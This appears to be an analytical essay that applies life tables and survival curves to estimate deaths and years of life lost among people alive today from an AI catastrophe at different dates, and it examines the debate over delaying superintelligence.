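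Japan is at the other extreme, with a median age of 50.2. *Japan Population Pyramid (2026)* implies that the world has as many births in about two days as Japan has in a year. Few Japanese people are now of childbearing age, so even if births per woman recovered, that would add few people under 30 by 2056.

Age and region can also reinforce each other. Using COVID-19's risks at each age, the pooled analysis estimated that 0.24% of infected people would die in a typical low-income country and 1.1% in a typical high-income one, with the difference due solely to age structure. A disease like that would kill a larger share of people in places such as Europe and Japan, where people alive today would make up more of the population anyway. Worse health care in poor countries could offset this by raising the risk at every age, so k in the formula has to vary by region as well as by age.

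Migration makes all the national figures approximate, and it also makes the shortcut less reliable for a single country. Japan's official projection assumes that about 160,000 more foreign residents will arrive than leave each year. Over thirty years that is 4.8 million people, or about 5% of the 2056 population. Any of them killed in a catastrophe would count toward Japan's death toll, but not toward deaths among people living in Japan today.

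The problem is bigger in the 52 countries and areas where the UN Population Division expects immigration to be the main source of population growth through 2054, including Australia, Canada and the United States. The world total avoids the problem as long as each person counts once, in the region where they live when the catastrophe strikes.

### Deaths spread over several years

A catastrophe could go on killing people for years through famine, disease or the collapse of health care. Some of the people who died in those years would have died anyway, so counting every death would overstate the toll.

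Suppose a catastrophe begins on 1 July 2056 and gives everyone an extra 4% risk of death a year for five years. By then, people alive today would have a normal death rate of about 1.7% a year, so their total death rate would rise to 5.7%. Their number would fall from 5,996 million to 4,471 million by July 2061.

| Counting people alive today, from July 2056 to July 2061 | Millions |
|---|---|
| All deaths | 1,525 |
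| Deaths caused by the catastrophe | 1,070 |
| Shortfall in the number still alive in July 2061 | 1,032 |

We apply the normal death rate each year to the people still alive and subtract those deaths, 455 million in total, to get the 1,070 million. The 1,032 million is the difference between the number alive in July 2061 and the 5,503 million who would have been alive without the catastrophe. It is 38 million lower because 38 million of the catastrophe's victims would have died of something else by 2061.

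The 1,070 million figure is the right comparison for the toll of a sudden catastrophe, which also includes people who had only a few months left to live. The gap between the two measures can be much wider when the victims are old. In the invented catastrophe that mostly kills the old, about a quarter of the 988 million dead would have died within five years anyway. Whether those deaths should count for less is a question about years of life lost.

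Historians of the 1918 pandemic make a similar correction by subtracting the usual number of deaths at each age. *The Relationship between Tuberculosis and Influenza Death during the Influenza (H1N1) Pandemic* notes that this shrinks the toll among the elderly but leaves the peak among young adults. The result can be negative, as it would be for people over 65 in Saint Joseph. An estimate of the net effect on the population should include these negative numbers.

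The count also needs an end date. The Saint Joseph study treats an epidemic as lasting while monthly deaths stay above the upper limit of their normal range, which it calculates from 1910 to 1914. A similar rule for an AI catastrophe would stop the count once death rates at each age had returned to the range projected without the catastrophe. For COVID-19, that would have taken about three years, because the UN Population Division says life expectancy has been back at its pre-pandemic level in nearly all countries since 2022.

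If the damage were permanent, death rates might never return to normal, and the count would need a fixed time limit. The choice of limit can change the count a lot. If the extra 4% risk lasted ten years instead of five, the catastrophe would cause about 1.9 billion deaths among people alive today. Waiting until the effects are over doesn't work for measuring the shortfall either, because it drops to zero once everyone alive today would have died anyway.

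Over several years, the age that separates people alive today from those born later rises, from 30 in July 2056 to 35 in July 2061. If the cutoff stayed at 30, the death count would gradually include people born between 2026 and 2031, a group of more than 600 million by July 2061.

Comparing the world population after a catastrophe with the projected population would overstate the death toll. Population Matters' *Reproductive Rights and the UN's 2024 Population Projections* (2024) reports that the UN expects the world population to pass 10 billion by 2061. If a catastrophe left fewer people than that, part of the shortfall would be children who were never born because of it.

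## Counting the years of life that survivors would lose

A catastrophe in 2056 would kill 28% fewer of the people alive today than one in 2026, and the people it killed would lose 57% fewer years of life in total. The average age of people alive today is 34. Those who reach July 2056 will all be at least 30, and their average age will be about 55. They would lose about 26.5 years each on average, compared with 44.8 in a 2026 catastrophe.

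A count of deaths doesn't measure the years of life lost, because it gives the same weight to a newborn with more than 70 years left and a 90-year-old with four or five.

### Weighting each age by the years it has left

To count the years, we multiply the number of survivors of each age by the remaining life expectancy at that age and add up the results:

years lost = sum over all ages a of S(a) × e(a)

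S(a) is the number of survivors aged a just before the catastrophe, and e(a) is their remaining life expectancy. Dividing the sum by the total number of survivors gives the average loss.

The values of e(a) come from GeoRank's *Life expectancy*, which reproduces the UN's 2026 life table for the world. It lists the average age at death for people who have reached each age, so we subtract their current age to get the years they have left. For example, people who have reached 30 die at 78.0 on average, so they have 48.0 years left. We take the numbers of survivors from the simplified life table with falling death rates and scale them to the UN-based totals.

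For example, the 595.5 million people now aged 30 to 34 have about 45.75 years left each, or 27.2 billion years in total. By July 2056, about 526 million of them will still be alive, aged 60 to 64, with 19.8 years left each, or 10.4 billion years in total. The group will have lost 12% of its members and 62% of its remaining years.

| Catastrophe on 1 July | Survivors (billions) | Average years lost | Total years lost (billions) | Survivors, as a share of 2026 | Years lost, as a share of 2026 |
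|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 8.30 | 44.8 | 372 | 100% | 100% |
| 2031 | 7.99 | 41.5 | 331 | 96% | 89% |
| 2041 | 7.28 | 35.2 | 256 | 88% | 69% |
| 2056 | 6.00 | 26.5 | 159 | 72% | 43% |

The total falls faster than the number of survivors because the average loss per survivor also falls. In 2056 there are 72% as many survivors, and they lose on average 59% as many years each, so the total is about 43% as large.

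We can check the 2056 total by subtracting the years that people live before the catastrophe. People alive today will live a combined 217 billion years or so between July 2026 and July 2056, and subtracting those from 372 billion leaves 155 billion. The other 4 billion come from using falling death rates to count the survivors, which means more people reach 2056 than the 2026 life table implies.

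The 2026 average also agrees with an older estimate. *The coming acceleration of global population ageing* (Lutz, Sanderson and Scherbov, 2008) put the mean age of the world's people at 30, with an average of 44 years left to live, according to Science News' *Getting Old, Faster and Faster*.

Counting years of life can show a clear difference between two plans that prevent almost the same number of deaths. In the earlier example, cutting the 2041 risk by one percentage point prevented slightly more expected deaths among people alive today than cutting the 2056 risk by 1.2 points. But it would save 2.6 billion expected years of life, compared with 1.9 billion for the 2056 cut. The 2056 cut would have to be about 1.6 points to save as many years.

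### Correcting Lewis's estimate

In *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction*, Lewis (2018) made a similar quick estimate to work out what preventing extinction is worth on *person-affecting* views, which give little or no weight to bringing additional happy people into existence. He assumed a world population of 7.6 billion, a mean age of 38 and a life expectancy of 70.5 years. He then subtracted the mean age from the life expectancy, "very naively" as he put it, to get 32.5 years lost per person, or 247 billion years in all.

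The mean age is too high. In Visic's UN figures by age group, the world's mean age in 2026 is about 34.3, and the world was younger in 2018. If it was 30 when Lutz and colleagues measured it, the 2018 figure was probably 32 or 33. Lewis's life expectancy is slightly too low, since GeoRank gives 72.4 years for 2018. But the biggest error comes from the subtraction itself, as we can see by correcting his inputs one at a time with 2026 data:

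| Calculation | Average years lost | Total for 7.6 billion people (billions of years) |
|---|---|---|
| Lewis's figures, 70.5 − 38 | 32.5 | 247 |
| With a mean age of 34.3 | 36.2 | 275 |
| With a life expectancy of 73.8 as well | 39.5 | 300 |
| With remaining life expectancy at each age | 44.8 | 340 |

Using 2026 data for a 2018 population should make little difference, because the population was a year or two younger on average in 2018 but faced somewhat higher death rates. On these figures, Lewis's total was about 27% too low. He used that total to estimate that reducing extinction risk costs an average of $9,200 per year of life saved. Correcting it lowers the estimate to about $6,700, if the rest of his model stays the same.

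### Why subtracting age gives too few years

In GeoRank's table, people who have reached 80 live to 88.5 on average, so they have 8.5 years left. Subtracting 80 from the world's life expectancy of 73.8 would give an impossible −6.2 years.

| Current age | Life expectancy at birth minus age | Remaining life expectancy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73.8 | 73.8 |
| 10 | 63.8 | 66.8 |
| 30 | 43.8 | 48.0 |
| 50 | 23.8 | 30.0 |
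| 65 | 8.8 | 17.9 |
| 80 | −6.2 | 8.5 |

The gap arises because life expectancy at birth includes people who die young. About 2.6% of babies die before their first birthday, and those who reach it live to 75.7 on average, almost two years longer than the average for all newborns.

Subtracting a person's age from life expectancy at birth gives the right number of remaining years only for newborns, and too few at every later age. It also gives negative years to more than 340 million people aged 75 or over, which cancel out some of younger people's remaining years in the total. At 2026 death rates, people alive today would die at an average age of 79.1, which is 5.3 years above life expectancy at birth. Bostrom's figure of 40 years is too low for the same reason.

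The error grows as the group ages. In 2056 the survivors' mean age will be about 55.5, so subtracting it from 73.8 gives 18.3 years. That is 8.2 years too few, and using that figure would cut the total from 159 billion years to about 110 billion.

### Adding the years of people born since

Lewis warned that if we count only people alive now, spending the same money ten years later does less good, because some of them will have died and been replaced by people who carry little moral weight on this view. By 2036, about 8% of people alive today would have died, but the total years of life left to the group would have fallen by about 21%, from 372 billion to 293 billion.

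The result is very different if we also count people born between now and 2056. They will be under 30 that year, so they will have about 62 years left on average.

| Catastrophe on 1 July | Years lost by survivors (billions) | Years lost by people born since (billions) | Total (billions) | Average for the exposed population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 372 | 0 | 372 | 44.8 |
| 2031 | 331 | 48 | 379 | 43.9 |
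| 2041 | 256 | 135 | 391 | 42.3 |
| 2056 | 159 | 241 | 400 | 40.5 |

People born since 2026 make up 39% of the exposed population in 2056 but would lose 60% of the years. The total number of years lost rises by 8% between 2026 and 2056. The exposed population grows by 19%, but the average loss per person falls from 44.8 years to 40.5 because the world's population is getting older. This fall fits Lewis's expectation that ageing would make preventing extinction somewhat less valuable, "but not dramatically" so.

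Lewis pointed out that some person-affecting views would use the larger total, because they count everyone who will exist anyway, including people not yet born. Carl Shulman objected in a comment that small changes now alter which people are conceived later, so almost nobody born in 2040 is bound to exist whatever we do. Such a view would have to be concerned with the number of future people, or with whoever takes each place in the population, instead of particular individuals.

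Another commenter on Lewis's post described a model that assumed 9.8 billion people in 2050 would lose 25 quality-adjusted life years each. A year in full health counts as one *quality-adjusted life year*, and a year of illness counts as less. The total, 245 billion, is almost the same as Lewis's, but the agreement doesn't support either figure. The average person in 2050 would have about 41 years left, so 25 is right only if an average remaining year is worth about 0.6 of a healthy one.

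### When the victims are mostly old or mostly young

For catastrophes that kill only part of the population, counting years can change which one looks worse. In the three invented examples from the previous section, each catastrophe kills 988 million people in 2056:

| Catastrophe | Deaths among people alive today (millions) | Years they lose (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| Even | 600 | 16 |
| Mostly old | 980 | 11 |
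| Mostly young | 320 | 12 |

The catastrophe that mostly kills the old kills three times as many people alive today as the one that mostly kills the young, but takes slightly fewer years of life from people alive today. The catastrophe that kills evenly across ages takes the most years from this group because it kills many people in their forties and fifties as well as people in their thirties. If people born after today are also counted, the catastrophe that mostly kills the young takes the most years, about 54 billion, compared with 40 billion for the even one and 12 billion for the one that mostly kills the old.

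### What the totals assume about later life

The totals count a year of illness the same as a year of good health. According to GeoRank, a newborn can expect 62.1 years in full health, or 84% of a 73.8-year life. A 60-year-old can expect 14 healthy years out of 21.7, or 65%. The survivors in 2056 will be older, so adjusting for health would lower the 2056 total by a larger percentage than the 2026 total. Lewis thought the adjustment would be modest overall. Halving the total would mean rating everyone's remaining years about as bad as life with major depression or blindness.

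The count also assumes that an extra year of life is good for the person who lives it. One commenter doubted that this is true for the average human. Lewis replied that in the World Values Survey's 2014 wave, Egypt was the only country where fewer than half of people said they were happy or very happy, although data were missing for many poorer countries.

Remaining life expectancy is also calculated from 2026 death rates, which will probably fall. World life expectancy rose by 8.4 years between 1995 and 2024 (Magobe 2024, *New UN report shows prospects for global life expectancy*). If death rates kept falling by 0.9% a year for the rest of everyone's lives, people alive today would lose about 405 billion years in a 2026 catastrophe and 188 billion in a 2056 one, so the 2056 total would be 46% of the 2026 total instead of 43%. Lutz and colleagues, whose projections also allow for longer lives,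 expect the world's mean age to rise by 15 years by the end of the century but the average number of years left to fall by only three. In North America, they expect the years left to rise from 43 to 48 even as the population ages.

We have not discounted future years, so a year that someone would have lived in 2090 counts as much as one in 2057. A discount rate of 3% a year could move the comparison either way, depending on when the discounting starts. If it starts at each catastrophe, the 2056 total is just over half of the 2026 total, because discounting gives less weight to the distant years that only young people would have lived to see. If it starts in 2026 for both catastrophes, the 2056 total is about a fifth of the 2026 total.

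Radical life extension would matter far more than any of these. Suppose new treatments would give everyone still alive in July 2056 another 1,400 years on average, the figure Bostrom uses for life after a successful launch of superintelligence. A catastrophe just before then would take 6.0 billion × 1,400 = 8,400 billion years from people alive today. A catastrophe in 2026 would take those years plus the 217 billion that people would have lived while waiting for the treatments. The earlier catastrophe would still be worse, but by less than 3%. The later catastrophe could take more years only if the treatments would have arrived in the world where the catastrophe comes late but not in the one where it comes early. In that case, the 2056 catastrophe would take more than twenty times as many years from people alive today as the 2026 one.

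## Using the share when the date is uncertain

The death tolls in the earlier sections each assumed a date. Since nobody knows the date, an expected toll has to give every year its own chance of catastrophe:

expected deaths among today's people = sum over years t of p(t) × s(t) × N × k(t)

Here p(t) is the chance that the catastrophe strikes t years after the start date, s(t) is the surviving share, N is the present population of 8.30 billion, and k(t) is the proportion of survivors killed. The values of p(t) add up to the total probability of catastrophe, which is less than 100% because the catastrophe may never happen.

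People often state a risk as a chance per year, given that the catastrophe has not happened yet. The probability p(t) is that chance multiplied by the chance that the catastrophe has not happened before year t. With a risk of 1% a year, the chance that it comes in the thirtieth year is 0.99²⁹ × 1%, or 0.75%. The total over thirty years is 26%, not 30%.

### An early and a late set of odds

Suppose there is a 1% chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone, and that it would come in 2031, 2041 or 2056. The early odds put 60% of that chance on 2031, 30% on 2041 and 10% on 2056. The late odds are 10%, 30% and 60%. For the early odds, the sum is

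1% × (0.6 × 7,988 + 0.3 × 7,284 + 0.1 × 5,996) = 75.8 million

| | Early odds | Late odds |
|---|---|---|
| Average surviving share | 91.3% | 79.3% |
| Expected deaths among people alive today, 1% total risk (millions) | 75.8 | 65.8 |
| Expected deaths among people alive today, 2% total risk (millions) | 151.6 | 131.6 |
| Expected deaths among everyone alive at the time, 1% total risk (millions) | 89.4 | 95.6 |

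Switching from the late odds to the early ones raises the expected death toll among people alive today by 15%, and even moving the whole risk from 2056 to 2031 would raise it by only a third. Doubling the probability of an AI catastrophe would double the toll. Estimates of that probability differ by far more than a third, so refining the probability would improve an estimate of the toll more than the same amount of work on the date.

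The date can still matter a lot because it can affect the estimated probability of a catastrophe. Someone who expects advanced AI soon may also think there is too little time to make it safe, and would then use a higher total risk with the early odds. If the toll includes everyone alive at the time, rather than only people alive today, it is larger under the late odds because the world population is still growing.

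### Why the average date gives too many survivors

Looking up the surviving share at the average date gives too high an answer, because today's population dies off faster as it ages. Suppose a catastrophe is equally likely in 5 years and in 25. The average date is 15 years away, when 87.7% of today's people will be alive. The share is 8.5 percentage points higher at 5 years and 10.0 points lower at 25, so the average share is 87.0%.

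The approximation s(t) ≈ 1 − 0.00715t − 0.00007t² shows how big the error is. The middle term averages out exactly, and the last one leaves

overstatement ≈ 0.00007 × variance of the date

The variance is the average squared distance, in years, from the average date. It is 62 for the early odds and 81 for the late ones, so using the average date overstates the share by about 0.4 percentage points (36 million survivors) for the early odds and 0.6 points (47 million) for the late ones. These errors are small compared with the other uncertainties.

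For dates beyond about fifty years, the error can change direction, because by then the yearly losses have stopped growing and the curve starts to level off. If a catastrophe is equally likely in 5 years or in 100, the average surviving share is about 49%, but the share at the midpoint, 52.5 years away, is about 46%.

### What the AI forecasts date

Forecasts of AI progress give a rough range for t. The forecasting website Metaculus (July 2026), in its list of questions on AGI, showed August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the first general AI system. The Forecasting Research Institute (June 2026), in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, reported much later dates. The median forecast for AGI was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, who are people with strong forecasting records. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead of the AI Futures Project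 (April 2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, estimated that the length of task AI systems can complete doubles every four to four and a half months. This rate fits the earlier dates better than the later ones, though it doesn't itself give a date.

About 98% of people alive today will still be alive in August 2028, 95% in October 2032, 82% in 2047 and 79% in 2050. The forecasts differ partly because they use different definitions of AGI. The Institute's definition is demanding because it requires AGI to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. Its dates also assume that AGI arrives before 2100. Its median expert gave that an 80% chance, so the implied chance of AGI by 2050 is about 40%.

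All of these are dates for what AI can do. None is a date for a catastrophe, which could come years later or never. Getting from one to the other takes two more estimates:

p(t) = sum over years u up to t of a(u) × c(u) × l(t − u)

a(u) is the chance that AI reaches the dangerous level in year u, c(u) is the chance that this ever leads to catastrophe, and l(t − u) is the chance that the catastrophe then takes t − u years to arrive. A fixed delay of five years would lower the surviving share from 95% to 91% for the October 2032 date, and from 79% to 73% for 2050.

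### Earlier models for one person

A few years ago, two pseudonymous posts on the Effective Altruism Forum made this calculation for a single person. Their inputs are out of date, but the method is the same. In their case, s(t) is one person's chance of still being alive at time t, and the population's surviving share is the average of those chances over 8.3 billion people.

The 2022 model estimated the risk of death for a 23-year-old man in Britain. It combined a UK actuarial table with Ajeya Cotra's forecast of when AGI would arrive and Joseph Carlsmith's 7.9% estimate of the chance that AGI leads to an existential catastrophe. In the model, the man had a 3.7% chance of dying from AI over thirty years and a 5.3% chance of dying from anything else, so AI accounted for 41% of his risk of dying in that period. One commenter pointed out that Carlsmith's 7.9% includes futures in which humanity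 loses power without dying out, so it overstates the risk of death.

The 41% also depends on his age and country. Worldwide, 28% of people alive today will die of ordinary causes within thirty years, so the same AI risk would account for only about a tenth of the deaths.

The 2023 model simulated the life of an American born in 2001. In the simulations, AGI arrived on a Metaculus timeline with a median of 2034 and either killed everyone or didn't. If people survived, there was an 80% chance that AGI would eventually lead to a cure for ageing, after five years on average. The person had a 10% chance of dying before AGI, a 35% chance of dying from it and a 43% chance of living to see ageing cured. Most of the remaining 12% came from simulations in which nobody ever cured ageing.

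The author reran the model with later dates and a risk that fell from 15% in 2023 to 1% by 2060. The chance of dying from AGI then dropped to between 1% and 4% for most people. The later dates contributed to that drop mainly because the risk would be lower when AGI arrived, and much less because more people would die of something else first.

### Risk spread evenly over a century

Estimates of other risks often cover a whole century, with no reason to prefer one year over another. The average surviving share then has a simple form. Someone who lives another 30 years is alive for 30 of the next 100, and someone who lives another 60 is alive for 60 of them. Averaged over the whole population, the share alive at a random date is

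average share ≈ average remaining life expectancy / 100

The area under the survival curve equals the average number of years people have left. The formula leaves out anyone still alive more than a hundred years from now, which makes almost no difference.

At 2026 death rates, people alive today have 44.8 years left on average, so on average 45% of them will be alive at a random date in the next century. If death rates keep falling by 0.9% a year, they have about 49 years left and the share is 49%. A little under half is a good working figure. Using the share alive at the average date, fifty years from now, happens to give a similar answer, because about half of today's people will be alive then.

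A well-known estimate on the Effective Altruism Forum shows what this does to a cost. It asked how much it costs to save a present life by reducing the risk of extinction from engineered or natural diseases:

$250 billion / (8 billion people × 1% × 3%) = $104,167

The 3% is the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of the risk this century, and the 1% is the share of that risk the money would remove. A commenter objected that people now alive will gradually be replaced during the century, and that the survivors will be older, with fewer years to lose. If 45% to 49% of them are alive on average, the spending saves about 1.1 million of today's people in expectation instead of 2.4 million, at $213,000 to $233,000 each. If "this century" ends in 2100, the period is shorter, so the average share rises to about 60% and the cost falls to around $170,000 per person.

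The correction roughly doubles the cost, but the other inputs are uncertain by much more than a factor of two. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, the source of the $250 billion figure, uses three models of the risk. The highest-risk model gives a range of 0.0005 to 0.02 expected catastrophes a century. Replacing the 3% with those two values gives $6.25 million and $156,250 per life, a forty-fold difference, before allowing for deaths in the meantime. The paper found costs as low as 12 cents per year of life because it counted the lives of future generations.

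The same forum post put the cost of reducing AI risk at $375 per life and of improving animal welfare at the equivalent of $450. Spreading the AI risk evenly over a century raises the AI figure to about $800, which makes animal welfare cheaper. The AI figure is $411 with the early odds, still below animal welfare, and $473 with the late odds, slightly above it. These estimates are too rough to justify choosing between causes on gaps this small. Counting only those alive now would also reduce the value of animal welfare reforms. Most farmed chickens live between 40 days and two years, so the animals that benefit have usually not hatched when the work begins.

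Lewis also assumed a 1% risk spread evenly over a century, but he priced only one year's spending, in 2018, when almost everyone he was counting would still be alive. Continuing the programme for a hundred years would save less than half as many of those people per dollar. He thought the risk was plausibly lower at first and higher later, which would reduce the value further.

The correction is smaller for a shorter period. A commenter on his post calculated a cost of $125 per life saved, assuming a 10% risk of AI killing everyone within fifty years. Averaged over those fifty years, 77% of people alive today would still be alive, so the corrected cost is about $163.

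### Preventing a catastrophe or postponing it

A count of deaths can obscure the difference between preventing a catastrophe and postponing it. Prevention lets people live out the rest of their lives, while postponement gives them only the extra years before the catastrophe arrives.

Suppose a catastrophe that would have killed everyone in July 2031 comes in July 2041 instead. It kills 704 million fewer of the people alive today, but only because those 704 million have already died of other causes. The benefit of the delay is ten more years for nearly everybody, or about 76 billion years of life in total. Preventing the catastrophe would have saved about 331 billion years of life. If the toll includes everyone alive when the catastrophe strikes, the delay raises it from 8.63 billion to 9.23 billion, even though people live longer.

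So p(t) should describe how a policy affects the whole range of dates. Suppose there is a 10% chance of catastrophe in 2031, and a policy moves that risk to 2036 without reducing it. Expected deaths from the catastrophe among people alive today fall from 799 million to 765 million, but only because some of those people would die of other causes first. Cutting the 2031 risk from 10% to 9.6% would produce the same fall, and about 34 million people in expectation would avoid the catastrophe and live on.

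Whether a pause in AI development prevents or merely postpones depends on what happens during it. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models a lab that stops to do safety research and then resumes exactly the path it would have followed. It measures the risk still ahead as

A(t) = ∫ λ(u) du, from t to T

where λ(u) is the hazard at time u, here of a catastrophe instead of an individual death, and T is the end of the development path. Research during the pause can make the rest of the path safer, but the world is exposed to some risk while the lab is learning. A longer pause lowers the chance of catastrophe only if the protection it adds outweighs that extra exposure.

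If the lab learns nothing useful during a pause, the pause only delays the remaining risk. The assumption that the lab then returns to the same path may also be wrong. Computing power keeps growing during a pause, so the lab may move faster afterwards than it would have without one.

### The case against delay

The survival curve also gives the number of people who would die during a delay in advanced AI. If superintelligence would cure ageing and most diseases, those people would miss the cure. About 312 million of the people alive today will die in the next five years and about 1.02 billion in the next fifteen.

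Bostrom compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal. He rejects the more common comparison with Russian roulette because, even if superintelligence is never launched, everyone now living will die without better medicine.

The size of the trade-off follows from the surviving share. Suppose a launch now has a risk x of killing everyone, and a launch after d years has a lower risk y. If a successful launch would stop almost all deaths at once, waiting leaves more of today's people alive after the launch when

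s(d) × (1 − y) > 1 − x

| Risk if launched now | Risk must fall below, after 5 years | After 15 years | After 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6.5% | Impossible | Impossible |
| 20% | 16.9% | 8.8% | Impossible |
| 50% | 48.0% | 43.0% | 30.8% |

With a 10% risk of catastrophe, a five-year wait is worthwhile on this measure if safety work removes a little over a third of the risk. A wait of more than about twelve and a half years can't be worthwhile even if it eliminates the risk, because more than 10% of people alive today would die during the wait. With a 50% risk, even a thirty-year wait is worthwhile if the risk falls below 31%.

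Bostrom's models compare expected years of life. He finds that the best delay is usually under ten years unless the starting risk is very high and safety improves slowly. A long wait is unnecessary if safety improves very fast, and it achieves little if safety improves very slowly. He assumes a constant risk of death, which makes some of these waits too short, as an earlier section showed, but people would still die during the delay if he corrected this.

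He would save the waiting for late in the process, once AGI exists and researchers can test the actual system. He calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning develop AGI quickly, then perhaps pause briefly before deploying it fully. He also lists ways a pause could backfire. Development could move to less careful companies or countries, chips could keep improving during the pause so that AI jumps suddenly when it ends, or a temporary ban could become permanent.

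### Replies to the case against delay

The option with the better average odds can be worse for some age groups. If launching now carries a 10% risk of catastrophe and waiting fifteen years would remove it, launching now gives everyone a 90% chance of surviving to see the benefits. Waiting gives people under 30 a 98% chance, those aged 30 to 49 a 94% chance, those aged 50 to 64 a 79% chance and those aged 65 or over a 38% chance. The average with waiting is 87.7%, so launching now is better for the population as a whole. But the two younger groups, who make up 74% of the present population, would on average have better odds with the wait.

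Bostrom accepts that the old and the sick have more reason to want an early launch. He argues that giving extra weight to the worst-off would shorten the optimal delay, because on average they have less time left to live and less to lose.

In *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom objects that Bostrom doesn't mention consent. He would require the agreement of at least "a solid majority of the world's population" before anyone builds superintelligence. The differences between age groups show why a vote could go against the average. Haggstrom also doubts that people value their lives as the model assumes. He expects that most would refuse to accept even a 1% risk of an AI apocalypse in 2030 in exchange for living to 1,000. He says it would be paternalism to calculate their interests for them and launch anyway.

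The expected number of lives lost to delay also depends on how likely superintelligence is to end most deaths. If the chance is only 50%, the expected loss from waiting five years is about 156 million lives instead of 312 million. Progress without superintelligence would also reduce the loss. In the earlier scenario where death rates halve in 2035, 21% of people alive today would die during a thirty-year wait, instead of 28%. Bostrom says that if people became confident that ageing would slow by 90% within five years, it might make sense to wait fifty years for superintelligence. A critic replied that he never estimates how likely such a breakthrough is, although he models the pace of safety research in detail.

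Others in the debate question whether deaths during a delay should count the same as deaths in a catastrophe. One argued that regulators who slow down research fail to prevent deaths from disease, whereas a developer whose AI kills people has caused their deaths. An opponent answered that a government that forcibly stops companies from developing a cure is more like someone holding a surgeon at gunpoint. The distinction doesn't change the survival curve, but someone who accepts it would require the risk to be much lower before launching than the table shows.

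The choice of whom to count may be the largest disagreement. Haggstrom objects to leaving out future generations. In the preface to the forum version of his paper, Bostrom says that finding the best timeline overall would require considering other important factors. In 2003 he showed that if future generations count, even very long delays can be worthwhile when they lower the risk of extinction. Some people who favour faster development reject that reasoning because the number of possible future people is so large that the 8.3 billion alive today would barely affect the answer.
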